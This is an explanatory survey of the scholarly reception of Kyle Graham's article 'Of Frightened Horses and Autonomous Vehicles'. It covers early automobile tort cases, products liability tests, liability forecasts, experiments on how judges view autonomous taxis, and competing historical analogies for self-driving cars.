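# How legal scholars have used and disputed Kyle Graham's "Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles"

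## What does Graham's article argue, and how does it use history?

*Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* (2012) is a law review article by Kyle Graham, of Santa Clara University School of Law in California, about how tort law deals with new technologies. Tort law lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully caused their injuries. Graham looked at how courts first applied it to inventions such as automobiles, airplanes, radio and television, and Tasers (electric stun weapons), and identified five recurring themes. Autonomous vehicles, which drive themselves without human supervision at least under some conditions, prompted the article.

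Santa Clara's law school held a conference on the legal implications of autonomous vehicles, and Techdirt's *Another Future Clash* (2012) reported that a batch of law review papers came out of it. The papers appeared in *Santa Clara Law Review* volume 52, number 4 (2012), and their subjects included criminal liability, privacy, insurance and radio spectrum. Graham's article appeared alongside "The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System" by Marchant and Lindor (2012), of Arizona State University.

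### The liability rules

Most suits against drivers rest on negligence, so the plaintiff has to show that the driver had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused the injury through that failure. A suit against the car's manufacturer usually rests on products liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. In most American states, the plaintiff in such a suit has to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

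The important defects in autonomous vehicles are likely to be design defects, which are flaws in a product's intended design. Webb (2016), in *Products Liability and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes two tests that courts use for these defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, the plaintiff must prove that the product failed to perform as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that the design's danger outweighs its usefulness, and many courts also expect the plaintiff to show a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted.

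If an autonomous car misread a cyclist's movements and hit the cyclist, a jury applying the consumer expectations test would decide what people expect of such a car. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff would probably look for engineers who could testify that different sensors or software would have avoided the crash at an acceptable cost. Consumer expectations get harder to determine as products get more complex, and on Webb's reading, courts in automobile cases seem to prefer the risk-utility test.

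### Frightened horses and the rules they left behind

Graham's first theme is that the earliest cases over an invention may be unlike later ones and yet produce rules that last surprisingly long. Automobile law had an odd beginning, since the first published American decision in a tort suit over an automobile, *Mason v. West* (1900), concerned a horse frightened by a steam carriage.

A case from Attica, Indiana, shows how courts handled such suits. On May 10, 1902, a man named Brown and a companion had crossed the Wabash river in a one-horse buggy and were descending the approach to the bridge. The road was twenty feet wide, with steep banks and guard fences, and had no exit for 230 feet, until a cross-street. An automobile belonging to the Indiana Springs Company, the first of its kind in the community, came towards them. It was red, twelve feet long and eight and a half feet high, and people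 could hear it several hundred yards away. Brown alleged that it was doing twenty miles an hour. The horse was gentle but had never met an automobile on the road, and it panicked. Brown and his companion signalled and called to the men in the car to stop, but they drove on, and the horse bolted and overturned the buggy.

A jury found for Brown, and the state's supreme court affirmed. In the *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown* opinion, Hadley (1905) started from the position that using an automobile was not wrong in itself. Motor carriages had an equal right to the road, and their tendency to scare horses unused to them was no reason to prohibit them. The courts were concerned with "the adaptation and use, rather than the form or kind of conveyance". The drivers owed each other ordinary care. How much care that meant depended on the place, the other traffic, the horse's temper, whether the vehicle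 was new to the road and whether any feature of it tended to frighten animals.

Under this standard, the men in the car at the Attica bridge clearly had a duty to stop or slow down, because they could see that the horse was terrified and that Brown was stuck unless they did. The company objected that Brown had never alleged that its men knew what was frightening the horse, but Hadley replied that this was "not argument".

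Hadley's opinion was a judgment about one set of facts, and it treated the driver's signal and the horse's visible fright as two circumstances among several. Later courts were less flexible, as Richard Nixon, the future US president, noted in 1936 while a law student at Duke. According to his footnote in *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation*, courts began these cases with a standard of ordinary care, then laid down exact rules as the cases multiplied. A motorist who did not stop when the horse's driver signalled, or when the horse appeared frightened, was negligent per se, meaning negligent as a matter of law regardless of the other evidence. Legislatures passed similar statutes. In the end the driver of the horse "had little difficulty in making out his case".

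The change shifted power from juries to judges. A jury normally has to decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, but when the standard is a fixed rule, the judge can often see from the evidence that someone broke it and take the case away from the jury. In Nixon's view, defendants usually had more to gain from this, because juries already favoured plaintiffs. The horse cases were an exception, in which the rule helped plaintiffs.

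This history only partly fits Graham's claim that early rules persist. The best example of persistence in Nixon's comment is the "range of vision" rule, which courts had framed with unlit wagons in mind but which still influenced cases in the age of concrete highways. Cars had so often run into unlighted horse-drawn vehicles after dark that in 1909 a Wisconsin court made it negligence as a matter of law to hit an unlighted object at night, unless the driver could have stopped within the reach of the headlights. Most courts followed that rule until shortly before 1936, and several legislatures were by then enacting similar rules.

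Other fixed rules gradually lost force. Courts had long required travellers to look and listen before crossing a railroad, and many made motorists stop as well. In 1927 Justice Holmes went further and wrote that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was coming must get out of the car. Seven years later Justice Cardozo declined to apply that rule and advised caution in making rules of law without a "background of experience." Cardozo's worry is close to Graham's, but the episode also shows a court correcting a premature rule fairly quickly. The early cases had a more lasting effect on the general standard of liability. Lawyers had urged courts to hold motorists liable regardless of fault, but the courts refused from the beginning, and negligence is still the ordinary standard for drivers.

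### Analogies, and two uses of the past

The second theme is how courts find a rule when no precedent fits. They may draw an analogy based on similarity of form, but Graham argues that such analogies hold up poorly over time.

Lawyers who wanted motorists to be liable without fault had their own analogy, comparing the car to a vicious dog or an evil-tempered mule, whose keeper pays for the damage however careful he has been. That analogy failed at once, but a less dramatic one lasted. For decades, courts insisted that automobile cases followed the same rules as horse-and-buggy cases, even as they built up what Nixon described as a large body of law that applied to almost nothing but automobiles.

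Writers have proposed new analogies for autonomous vehicles, and elevators and autopilots are popular choices. Webb rejects both because an elevator moves along a single path and makes no complex decisions, while the autopilot of a ship or airplane requires a vigilant human who can intervene. The article *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* argues for horses because a horse, like an autonomous vehicle, can perceive and interpret the world around it. This analogy is based on function, so Graham's objection to analogies of form does not obviously apply to it, although analogies of function can mislead too.

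Graham's own use of history is easy to confuse with the kind he distrusts, in which a judge takes a rule from an analogy. If a judge decides that an autonomous vehicle resembles a horse, the law of runaway horses governs the case. Graham instead compares how the law absorbed several inventions to form an expectation about how litigation tends to develop. His comparison works even if a car does not resemble a Taser in any way, because lawyers and judges faced both with little to go on.

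Economic historians make the same kind of comparison. *Technological Innovations and Endogenous Changes in U.S. Legal Institutions, 1790-1920* traces how the American legal system handled steamboats, railroads, telegraphy, medical technologies and automobiles, and seeks to explain "adjudication by analogy", among other things. Reasoning by analogy spared courts some of the work of adjusting the law, but major innovations still created bottlenecks that required changes in the rules. Comparing histories also requires judging which inventions are similar enough to include, though less strictly than when reasoning by analogy.

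### Risks, early adopters and missing claims

The third theme is that it may be difficult to separate an innovation's unreasonable risks from its perceived benefits. In a passage that Rachlinski and Wistrich quote in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Graham calls it well understood that the public "can exaggerate the harms associated with an innovation." But perceived benefits can also distort how people see an innovation.

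Two courts took very different views of the automobile in 1905. In Indiana, Hadley wrote that the law keeps up with progress, and that other travellers must put up with inconvenience and even incidental injury from a new kind of vehicle if its operators take due care and it is compatible with the general use and safety of the road. In California, the supreme court upheld a county ordinance that banned motor vehicles from the highway between dusk and dawn. The Indiana case was about damages and the California case was about the validity of a ban, but neither court had much experience of how useful cars were or how dangerous they would turn out to be. In design cases, the risk-utility test centres on weighing a product's usefulness against its dangers, so it is hardest to apply when the product is new.

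Graham's fourth theme is that early adopters' claims may be harder to identify and win than claims that arise once the technology has a mainstream audience. Brown, who won his case, was in a buggy when somebody else's machine injured him, so he was not an early adopter. People hurt inside cars waited longer for some of their remedies. Webb treats *Larsen v. General Motors* as a landmark. In that case, the driver of a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair sued because a head-on collision had thrust the steering mechanism into his head, and the court held that a carmaker must use reasonable care to protect occupants in a crash. *Larsen* came more than sixty years after *Mason v. West*. The delay fits Graham's theme, but it had other causes. For a long time, courts turned away plaintiffs who had not dealt directly with the manufacturer, an obstacle unrelated to the novelty of cars.

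Finally, an innovation may generate few lawsuits for a significant period after it appears if potential plaintiffs and their lawyers are unsure whether the law gives them a claim, or whether they could win. In 1905 a commentator could discuss every reported case on the tort liability of automobile drivers in four pages. By 1936, Nixon estimated, a comprehensive treatment of the changes in the law would have required an encyclopedia. Uncertainty cannot explain all of this difference, because there were also far fewer cars in 1905. Measuring the effect Graham describes would require knowing how many injured people did not sue, which law reports do not record.

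Graham describes all five themes as tendencies, things that "may" happen, so an invention that did not fit one of them would not refute him.

### The forecast for driverless vehicles

Four years after the symposium, Graham and two colleagues who had also written for it used this kind of history to make a forecast. Glancy, Peterson and Graham (2016) wrote *A Look at the Legal Environment for Driverless Vehicles* for policymakers, in a series that keeps state highway departments up to date on the law. The report reviews how earlier policymakers dealt with railroads, steamboats, airplanes and conventional automobiles before it turns to vehicles with no human driver. Glancy and colleagues explain that they include this history because the law "often looks backward" for its rules, so past practice will lead policymakers to favor some responses over others.

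The National Academies report draws the general lesson from the history that policy evolves. Rules for driverless vehicles will probably start out basic, with the law of conventional vehicles as their frame of reference, and grow more far-reaching as driverless vehicles become common. The report also warns that the path can be unpredictable, because a single incident may prompt lawmakers to act.

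The three authors are more specific about injury suits, listing five reasons why tort law's response to new devices is hard to predict. People may not yet realise that they have a claim, estimates of risk may be poor or changing, suitable analogies may be missing, chance events may intervene, and early decisions may steer later ones, which they call path dependence. The list resembles Graham's 2012 themes, and the footnotes cite his article for the first three reasons. They conclude that history supports only probabilistic forecasts. Their own forecast also depends on stated assumptions, including that driverless vehicles will develop gradually, reach ordinary consumers and share the road with conventional cars for at least half a century. They leave open whether the vehicles might instead appear first in limited settings, such as urban transport for hire.

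Graham forecasts that injury litigation over driverless cars will mature in three stages. In the first, few cases will concern the driverless features themselves. The vehicles will be rare, their makers may sell mainly to institutions that agree to use them cautiously, and early users may struggle to recover damages if people see the vehicles as experimental and their users as having accepted the risk. Plaintiffs will tend to attack familiar targets, such as a person's decision to switch on the driverless mode in the wrong place, a missing warning or a bad sensor. Software is harder to criticise, except when the car does something plainly foolish such as running a red light. For those cases, Graham expects courts to compare the car with its closest substitute, a human driver in similar conditions. Because there will be so few early decisions, each could carry more weight than it deserves.

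This stage might be shorter for driverless vehicles. People already think of a car crash as grounds for a claim, the vehicles record a lot of data, and a software update issued after an accident could help a plaintiff's lawyer find the defect.

In the second stage, liability moves from the people using the vehicles towards the companies that make them and their software. Plaintiffs learn to challenge particular programming choices, helped by data that let them compare different companies' software. Courts may then have to review decisions that programmers made in advance about unavoidable accidents, such as whether a car should protect its occupant at the expense of a pedestrian. They may also have to decide whether driving software is a product or a service, since strict products liability does not cover services.

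By the third stage, most claims have become routine, as claims over conventional automobiles did between the 1920s and the 1960s. There should also be far fewer claims, because Graham expects autonomous vehicles to prevent many of the accidents that human drivers cause. Each remaining accident could involve several possible defendants, from the programmer to the local government that runs the road's communication system. Graham suggests that if dividing liability among them became too cumbersome, a form of no-fault insurance might suit autonomous vehicles better than it has suited conventional ones.

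## What have later writers cited the article for?

Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, and Rachlinski and Wistrich cite Graham's article at least three times between them, but none of those citations comes with a discussion of his argument. Both works were found by searching the web for articles on autonomous-vehicle liability and checking the footnotes for Graham's name. Such searches favour articles that are free to read online, so they can show what kinds of citation exist but not how common each kind is.

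All three are passing citations, since one only lists the article and the other two each borrow a point from it without discussing its argument. The 2016 National Academies report on driverless vehicles also cites the article, but Graham co-wrote the report, so the citation is little evidence of his influence on others. Like Graham, Pearl (2019), in *Hands Off the Wheel*, and Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, look to earlier upheavals in transport for guidance on autonomous vehicles, but this does not show that they drew on his work.

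### A list and a point about settlements

Bryant Walker Smith, who teaches law at the University of South Carolina, writes on page 44 that scholars have been studying products liability for automated driving for more than two decades. In note 213, he cites eighteen works in support, including Graham's 2012 article and the 2016 report. He does not comment there on Graham's argument.

Note 246, on page 52, is more specific, citing pages 1269–70 of Graham's article, along with the 2016 report, for the idea that settlements eventually reflect the results of trials. Only 3% of the roughly 4,000 motor vehicle injury cases that ended in federal district courts in 2015 reached trial, but lawyers use verdicts to judge what a claim is worth, so a few verdicts can set the amounts of many settlements. Smith expected the same to happen with automated driving once there were enough verdicts to go by, which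 matches the last stage of Graham's forecast, when claims become routine.

Smith also used a commercial database of cases from 2006 to 2015 to examine what those verdicts might be. In fatal-crash cases, defendants won 38% of verdicts on negligent driving claims, and the median award to winning plaintiffs was $2 million. Defendants won 64% of verdicts on products liability claims, where the median award was $5 million. If those patterns held as claims moved from drivers to manufacturers, plaintiffs would win less often but receive somewhat more when they won. People with minor injuries might not sue, because proving a defect usually requires expensive expert witnesses. That would produce the shortage of claims Graham describes in his fifth theme, but because of cost rather than the legal uncertainty he stresses. The figures come from crashes of conventional cars, and Smith warned that the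 database almost certainly contains some miscoded cases.

Smith used the 2016 report more than the 2012 article. He cites the report in at least five notes, one of which quotes its forecast of a shift in liability towards manufacturers. He evidently found a forecast about driverless cars more useful than a history of how courts had treated earlier inventions.

### A bigger slice of a smaller pie

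Smith mainly addressed the common belief that lawmakers must solve a "liability problem" before companies can put automated vehicles on the road. He concluded that existing products liability law, though imperfect, is probably compatible with these vehicles.

Smith reasons that human error plays a part in most crashes today, so most claims are negligence claims against drivers, and carmakers pay only a small proportion of the total cost. Once software makes the driving decisions, he argues, a much larger share of the remaining crashes will raise questions about the product. If automated vehicles also crash less, there will be less to pay for overall, and the industry would have what Smith calls a "bigger slice of a smaller pie". He does not claim to know whether carmakers would pay more in total than they do now.

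One of his examples shows how the industry's share of liability could exceed its contribution to crashes. A careless driver runs a stop sign at a rural intersection and hits a second car, seriously injuring the people in it. An attentive human driving the second car would probably owe nothing. If software was driving, the injured passengers might argue that it should have detected that the other car wasn't slowing down and taken evasive action. A jury might agree, even though it wouldn't expect such skilful driving from a human. The careless driver may have little insurance, which gives the passengers a strong reason to sue the manufacturer.

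Smith imagined a United States in which every vehicle drove itself and the industry paid 54% of what crashes cost society. He put the cost of crashes at $975 billion a year if automation brought no safety gain, which would make the industry's liability about 17 cents for every mile travelled. If automation halved the cost of crashes, the liability would be about 8 cents a mile, or 4 cents after subtracting what motorists already spend on liability insurance. With an 80% reduction, users would pay slightly less than they do now. The 54% is the share of the economic costs that insurers cover today, and Smith admitted that applying it to the industry was "essentially arbitrary". His numbers are useful mainly for showing that the cost per mile need not be prohibitive. For comparison, fuel had cost between 8 and 18 cents a mile since 1990, apparently with little effect on how far people drove.

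Recovering the same liability from new-car buyers alone would add about $15,000 to the price of each vehicle, even if crash costs were halved. Smith thought the industry might prefer to sell rides, because a company could then spread the cost over every mile and change its prices as it learned how often its vehicles crash.

Smith also used history, but differently from Graham. In 1993 a report commissioned by the Federal Highway Administration examined liability for "advanced vehicle control systems", an early name for technology that takes over part of the driving. It predicted that fear of lawsuits over catastrophic accidents would probably keep companies away from the technology unless the federal government limited their liability. The limits discussed ranged from capping damages to abolishing some or all tort claims. Over the next two decades, carmakers released many driver-assistance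 systems, which steer or brake while a human keeps watch, and invested heavily in full automation. They did so without special exemptions from state products liability law.

Smith took this as a refutation, while acknowledging that the law had become friendlier to sellers in several ways during those years. Companies plainly were not deterred from entering the field, but the evidence is weaker on whether liability slowed them, because nobody can observe how quickly they would have moved with less of it. As a test of the same argument today, Smith proposed that a company that blames the law for holding it back could show a finished system and promise to release it if specific rules changed. Several companies had instead volunteered to accept liability. Volvo, for example, had announced that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode.

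### A remark about public fear, and two experiments on judges

Rachlinski, a law professor at Cornell, and Wistrich, a retired federal magistrate judge, cite Graham once, in note 3 on page 708. The note supports a sentence about people's suspicion of new technology and quotes his remark on page 1256 about the public exaggerating an innovation's harms. Graham himself called this point well understood, and Rachlinski and Wistrich do not discuss the rest of his third theme.

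They then tested whether judges share the public's suspicion. At training conferences for judges in Minnesota, Texas, Ohio, New York and Canada, and at others for federal judges, they handed out a short questionnaire before giving a talk. They estimate that more than 90% of those present filled it in. The 967 judges who took part each read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian. Some read that the taxi had a human driver, and the others read that it was fully autonomous with nobody at the wheel. Everything else was meant to be the same. A flash of light from a mirrored building had made the road appear clear to either the driver or the car's sensors. The same company owned both kinds of taxi, and the judges read that their accident rates were similar.

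In the first experiment, 531 judges divided fault between a taxi company and a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average they assigned the company 52% of the fault when the taxi drove itself and 43% when a person drove it. In the three states involved, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame recovers nothing. Of the judges who read about the self-driving taxi, 67% would have let the pedestrian recover something, compared with 51% of the others.

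In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers also varied the human driver's name. The company's average share of the fault was 39% when the driver was named Brad, 43% for DeShawn and 47% for Bonnie. The difference between Bonnie and the autonomous taxi was not statistically significant. The judges' apparent bias against machines therefore depended partly on which human driver they compared the machine with. Rachlinski and Wistrich suspected an old prejudice against women drivers.

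In the second experiment, 436 judges decided only how much to award the pedestrian for pain and suffering, which included lasting neck stiffness, headaches and numbness in one hand. This time he was in a crosswalk, the company accepted full liability, and the parties had already settled his medical bills and lost wages.

| | Autonomous taxi | Human-driven taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Average award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
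| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 | 21 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 23 | 15 |

The typical award was the same in both groups, and the difference came from extreme awards. Because a few very large awards can distort an average, the researchers also ran an analysis suited to skewed data and still found a significant effect. The effect was much larger among Republican judges, whose average award was $365,000 against the autonomous taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one. For Democratic judges, the averages were $430,000 and $409,000. Nearly a quarter of the judges gave no figure, and many of them said they had too little information.

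Rachlinski and Wistrich concluded that judges are biased against autonomous vehicles. They also discuss a reason other than bias for the result on fault. A driver blinded by glare has only a moment to react, whereas engineers have years to prepare for it, so a judge could reasonably find the machine's failure more blameworthy. The result on damages is harder to justify, because fault was no longer in dispute and the injuries were identical. Some judges may have imagined a harder impact with the autonomous vehicle, since human drivers often brake at the last moment, but they had a detailed description of the injuries.

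These experiments also differ from real litigation. The judges read a page or two about a fictional case, with no lawyers to argue that the technology prevents accidents. The researchers accept that the effect could fade as autonomous vehicles become familiar. They also predict that judges will develop legal rules that are too strict, but the judges did not rule on the law in either experiment. The experiments test the remark the researchers quote from Graham only indirectly, since nobody asked the judges how dangerous they thought autonomous vehicles were.

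### Abbott's reasonable computer

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, worked on the same problem, apparently without drawing on Graham. Note 21 of *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott 2018) lists earlier writing on tort liability and self-driving vehicles. The list includes Marchant and Lindor's article but not Graham's, which appeared in the same issue of the *Santa Clara Law Review*. Graham's name does not appear in any of the first 154 notes, which cover Abbott's history of machine injuries and the core of his proposal.

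Abbott objects that the law treats the same accident differently depending on whether a person or a computer caused it. Someone injured by a bad driver has to prove negligence, but if a computer drives just as badly, its manufacturer is strictly liable for a defect, however careful the manufacturer was. A business choosing between a human and a machine therefore has a reason to prefer the human, even when the machine is safer.

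He proposes to remove that difference once a manufacturer shows that its system is, on average, safer than a person. Courts would then judge the system's mistakes by the negligence standard, asking whether it acted as a reasonable person would have. If it did not, the manufacturer would still pay.

Abbott uses cranes to explain which machines would qualify. If a crane operator misjudges the location and drops a steel frame on a passer-by, the operator is negligent. If the crane tips over in normal use, its manufacturer is strictly liable. Under current law, the manufacturer is also strictly liable if an unmanned, computer-operated crane drops the frame in the wrong place. Abbott would apply negligence instead, because the computer was doing the operator's job. This would hold whether the software followed written rules or had learned its behaviour from data.

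His argument for weakening the manufacturer's liability rests on arithmetic. Suppose a human driver causes one death every 100 million miles and a computer causes one every billion. If each drives ten billion miles, the human will cause 100 deaths and the computer 10, for a total of 110. Making the computer ten times safer would cut the total to 101, while replacing the human with another computer as safe as the original would cut it to 20. So while many people still drive, getting more of them to switch saves more lives than improving the computers. This supports Abbott's rule only if liability is what slows the switch, and Smith's account of the 1993 prediction gives some reason to doubt that.

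The contrast between strict liability and negligence is also weakened because, as Smith points out, plaintiffs already have to prove something close to negligence for design defects, the most likely kind in driving software. The bigger change in Abbott's proposal may be that courts would look at what the car did instead of how its makers designed it. Plaintiffs could benefit when a car did something no sensible driver would do, since they would not have to find the flaw in the software. They would be worse off in cases like Smith's stop-sign crash, where the software drove as well as a reasonable person but a better system would have avoided the collision.

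Abbott would eventually close that gap by raising the standard. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use in their place, he would judge human drivers by what a computer would have done. A person doing their best could then be liable for an accident no human could have avoided. Later, he would hold computers to the standard of other computers.

Judged by Graham's themes, the proposal has two strengths. Abbott's analogy between a computer and a worker is based on what each does, so it avoids the similarities of form that Graham thinks hold up poorly over time. Because the standard rises as machines improve, it is also less likely than the old rules about horses and headlights to outlast the conditions that produced it.

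Graham's third theme is more of a problem for Abbott, whose rule depends on knowing that a new machine is safer than a person while evidence is still thin. For example, Abbott states that self-driving cars are safer than people, citing one known death in about 130 million miles on Tesla's Autopilot against a human rate of about one every 100 million. One death is too few to establish a rate, and Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, so he was comparing people driving with help to people driving without it. Abbott did plan for such mistakes. If a manufacturer predicted one death every 200 million miles and plaintiffs showed that the true figure was one every 50 million, the court would return to strict liability. But plaintiffs could show this only after enough people had died to reveal the true rate.

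## Is the arrival of the car the right history to consult?

Graham drew on several inventions, but he took his title and many of his examples from early automobiles. Other writers who looked to the past for guidance on autonomous vehicles chose different episodes. Pearl studied how Americans gave up horses, Gifford covered two centuries of machinery, and Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, studied the aircraft autopilot. They disagree about how much liability law is likely to change.

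### What law had to do with the horse's disappearance

Tracy Hresko Pearl, then a law professor at Texas Tech University, argues that legal scholars overestimate the importance of law when a technology transforms society. She identifies six influences on such a change: product bans, limits on when and where people may use a product, lawsuits, cost, convenience and consumer taste. She thinks the last three had the most influence on the switch from horses to cars.

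Hostility to cars was intense but did little to slow their spread. Mobs attacked automobiles in New York City at least thirteen times in 1904, yet by 1912 the city had more motor vehicles than horse-drawn carriages. Almost no jurisdiction banned cars outright. Businesses switched because motor vehicles needed no grain or rest between loads, and some families took out second mortgages to buy a car. By the time some cities banned horse-drawn carriages, hardly anyone objected, which is why Pearl compares law to a "clean-up crew". She expects human-driven cars to disappear in much the same way.

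Her own evidence suggests that law did a little more than clean up. Before 1890, a manure pile was a legal nuisance only if people could see or smell it. Once people learned that flies bred in manure and spread disease, the law began to treat the piles as nuisances in themselves. Health boards required covers, which made horses more expensive to keep.

Her forecast has a similar problem. She cites a survey in which only 20% of people would happily let an autonomous car drive, no questions asked, but 90% would at least consider buying one if it cut their insurance premium by 80%. Pearl counts this as an economic incentive rather than a legal one, but on Gifford's account it depends on a liability rule. Gifford expects owners' premiums to fall sharply because liability for most crashes will move to manufacturers, who will recover the cost through the price of the vehicle.

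In her abstract, dated June 2019, Pearl states that no legal scholar had explored the move from horses to cars "at any length". But she knew Graham's article, which the 2020 published version of her own article cites in ten notes, all in the pages on lawsuits. The conclusion of that version has the softer phrase "virtually no legal scholar". Her claim is defensible if she means the whole social change, which Graham did not study. Her further claim that scholars had not asked what role law played is harder to defend, since Graham had asked that about tort law.

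Pearl adopts several of Graham's themes and relies on him for part of her forecast, though she never argues with him. She wanted to know what makes people change vehicles, whereas he wanted to know how courts deal with the resulting injuries, so law could matter a great deal to his question even if it matters little to hers.

### Blaming the nearest human

The longest passage Pearl quotes from Graham is about blame. Early automobiles had serious defects. In December 1900, *Scientific American* remarked that many accidents had happened because tires came off the wheels that steered the car. Even so, when something went wrong, people tended to blame the driver rather than look closely at the machine. A driver's conduct was easier than a manufacturer's to compare with familiar standards of care.

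Pearl follows Graham in expecting the first lawsuits over autonomous vehicles to concern careless users. She suggests that plaintiffs may later challenge the older technology by arguing that letting a human drive is itself negligent.

Elish and Hwang, writing for the research institute Data & Society, found the same tendency in aviation over a much longer period. Engineers tried to prevent human error by giving pilots less and less to do, but pilots still took the blame for accidents. Lawrence Sperry's autopilot first flew successfully in 1913, and in 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic under automatic control while most of the crew played cards and read books.

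Elish and Hwang conclude that legislation and court rulings allowed a "relatively seamless integration" of autopilots into existing tort and products liability law, so they think a legal crisis over driverless cars is unlikely. They do not name Graham in their first 23 notes, although airplanes were among the inventions he compared.

Their history of aviation raises a doubt about the timing of Graham's forecast. He expects plaintiffs to concentrate on users only in the first stage, before liability moves towards manufacturers, but responsibility in aviation shifted little during a century of automation.

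Elish and Hwang did not think this was a good result. They wanted accountability to extend to the engineers and designers whose choices determine when and how a human can intervene. Elish (2020), in *Who Is Responsible When Autonomous Systems Fail?*, was more critical and wrote that ideas about liability "did not adequately keep pace with advances in technology". Her two descriptions are compatible, because courts can easily fit an autopilot into rules made for a pilot who controls the plane, but the pilot is then held responsible for decisions the equipment made.

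Aviation differs from driving in at least two relevant ways. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the federal government in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents, and the industry had lobbied for safety regulation. Some of the smoothness may have come from that early legislation rather than from the flexibility of tort law.

The other difference is that an airliner on autopilot still has a pilot. The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 likewise had a human on board to supervise it. MIT Technology Review reported a year later that Uber was clear of criminal liability but the safety driver could still face charges. A grand jury later indicted her for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. This resembles the aviation pattern, although a criminal case does not decide who pays damages. A driverless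 taxi has no pilot or safety driver to blame, so the history of autopilots is probably a better guide to driver-assistance systems than to autonomous vehicles.

### Two centuries of machines

Donald Gifford, a law professor at the University of Maryland, takes the position furthest from Elish and Hwang's. He argues that waves of new technology caused the most important changes in American tort law, and that autonomous vehicles will cause another. He was surprised that no other tort scholar or legal historian had traced this connection comprehensively. The manuscript of his article does not cite Graham.

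In Gifford's model, a new technology changes four things: how often people are injured, how severe the injuries are, how hard it is to prove a claim, and how useful society considers the technology. Multiplying the number of successful claims by their average size gives the total liability businesses face. Courts and legislatures respond by choosing negligence, strict liability, or a no-fault system that pays victims limited amounts regardless of who was careless.

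When claims become harder to prove, there is pressure to stop requiring proof of fault. Strict liability suits large claims, while no-fault compensation suits claims that are small compared with the difficulty of proving them. A technology's usefulness generally creates pressure against these changes, because lawmakers do not want liability to hold the technology back.

| Technology | What weighed most, in Gifford's account | Change in the law |
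|---|---|---|
| Railroads and industrial machinery, mid-1800s | Severe injuries, but strong support for industry | Negligence replaced strict liability |
| Factories, 1910s | Workers struggled to prove fault, and employers feared jury verdicts | Workers' compensation paid limited benefits without proof of fault |
| Cars, from the 1920s | A flood of claims, with payments limited by insurance policies | Some states adopted no-fault insurance, and elsewhere settlements became routine |
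| Mass-produced goods, 1960s to 1980s | Consumers struggled to prove fault | Courts adopted strict products liability, then partly retreated |

His argument depends mostly on the first row. Before industrialization, strangers rarely caused serious injuries, and Gifford thinks courts applied strict liability to the few claims they heard. Machines then began to injure far more people. In the anthracite coal mines of Pennsylvania, 6% of the workforce died each year during the 1850s and 1860s. Strict liability for such injuries might have discouraged investment in industries that Americans badly wanted, so courts made victims prove negligence.

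Historians dispute how abrupt this change was. Gary Schwartz found elements of negligence law before 1830 in the states he studied. He also found cases in California and New Hampshire in which courts were generous to people suing railroads and similar businesses. Gifford objects that Schwartz left out New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, where much of the country's industry was.

Gifford expects autonomous vehicles to bring far fewer crashes but worse injuries in those that remain. Proving a claim could require examining software from several vehicles and the roadside communication system. Because the vehicles would also be very useful, he predicts something like workers' compensation. Manufacturers and those responsible for the road infrastructure would pay into a pool, and a victim would not have to show which of them caused the crash. Congress would have to create this system, because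 courts could not impose its limits on damages and one state's limits would not protect a company that sells nationwide. Graham had raised no-fault insurance only as a possibility for the last stage of his forecast.

Gifford's model explains past changes better than it predicts new ones. More injuries mean more victims who need help, which favors easier recovery, but also higher costs for valued industries, which favors harder recovery. The severity of injuries is just as ambiguous. Gifford accepts that weighing the factors is "inherently a political choice", and he tests the model on the same episodes from which he derived it. His prediction also depends on the vehicles' equipment, since he concedes that proving liability may not be much harder than it is now if they carry event data recorders.

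### The horse as a precedent

In *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2018), David King expects courts to deal with autonomous vehicles case by case and not wait for legislation. He prefers the horse to other analogies because a horse, like an autonomous vehicle, can misread its surroundings and act dangerously as a result. King's abstract does not mention Graham, but abstracts seldom name other authors.

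Pearl quotes historians who listed, as one advantage of machines over horses, that machines do not "take fright at pieces of flying paper". But an autonomous car does something very similar when it brakes hard because its software mistakes a sheet of paper for an obstacle.

King compares what horses and autonomous vehicles do, so he avoids the analogies of form that Graham distrusted. But when a horse bolts, a court can ask what its owner knew about its temper and how the rider handled it. Nobody designed the horse, so these cases offer little help with disputes about design, which are likely to be the main disputes when an autonomous vehicle swerves.

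King also examines products liability, but the difference remains. The National Law Review's *Autonomous Vehicles and Emerging Tort Implications*, which takes up his analogy, notes that a car's programming can change after an accident. A manufacturer can send the same update to a whole fleet, but horses have to be retrained one by one.

A judge who accepted the comparison with animals would still have to choose a rule. The standard in the Attica bridge case was ordinary care, but the law has traditionally made owners strictly liable when their livestock trespass. Keating suggests in *Pouring New Wine into Old Skins* that this kind of strict liability might suit autonomous vehicles. He reasons that they are not moral agents, so responsibility has to pass through them to someone else. Opponents of early motorists made a similar argument when they compared cars to vicious dogs, and they lost.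 The comparison fits better now that the machine makes its own decisions, but it does not show which rule about animals should apply.

### Absorbed or remade

The answer depends on which episode one studies. Autopilots had a trained human at the controls, and the law hardly changed, while the history of railroads includes terrible injuries and a new standard of liability. Even within the history of the car, the answer also depends on the length of the period studied.

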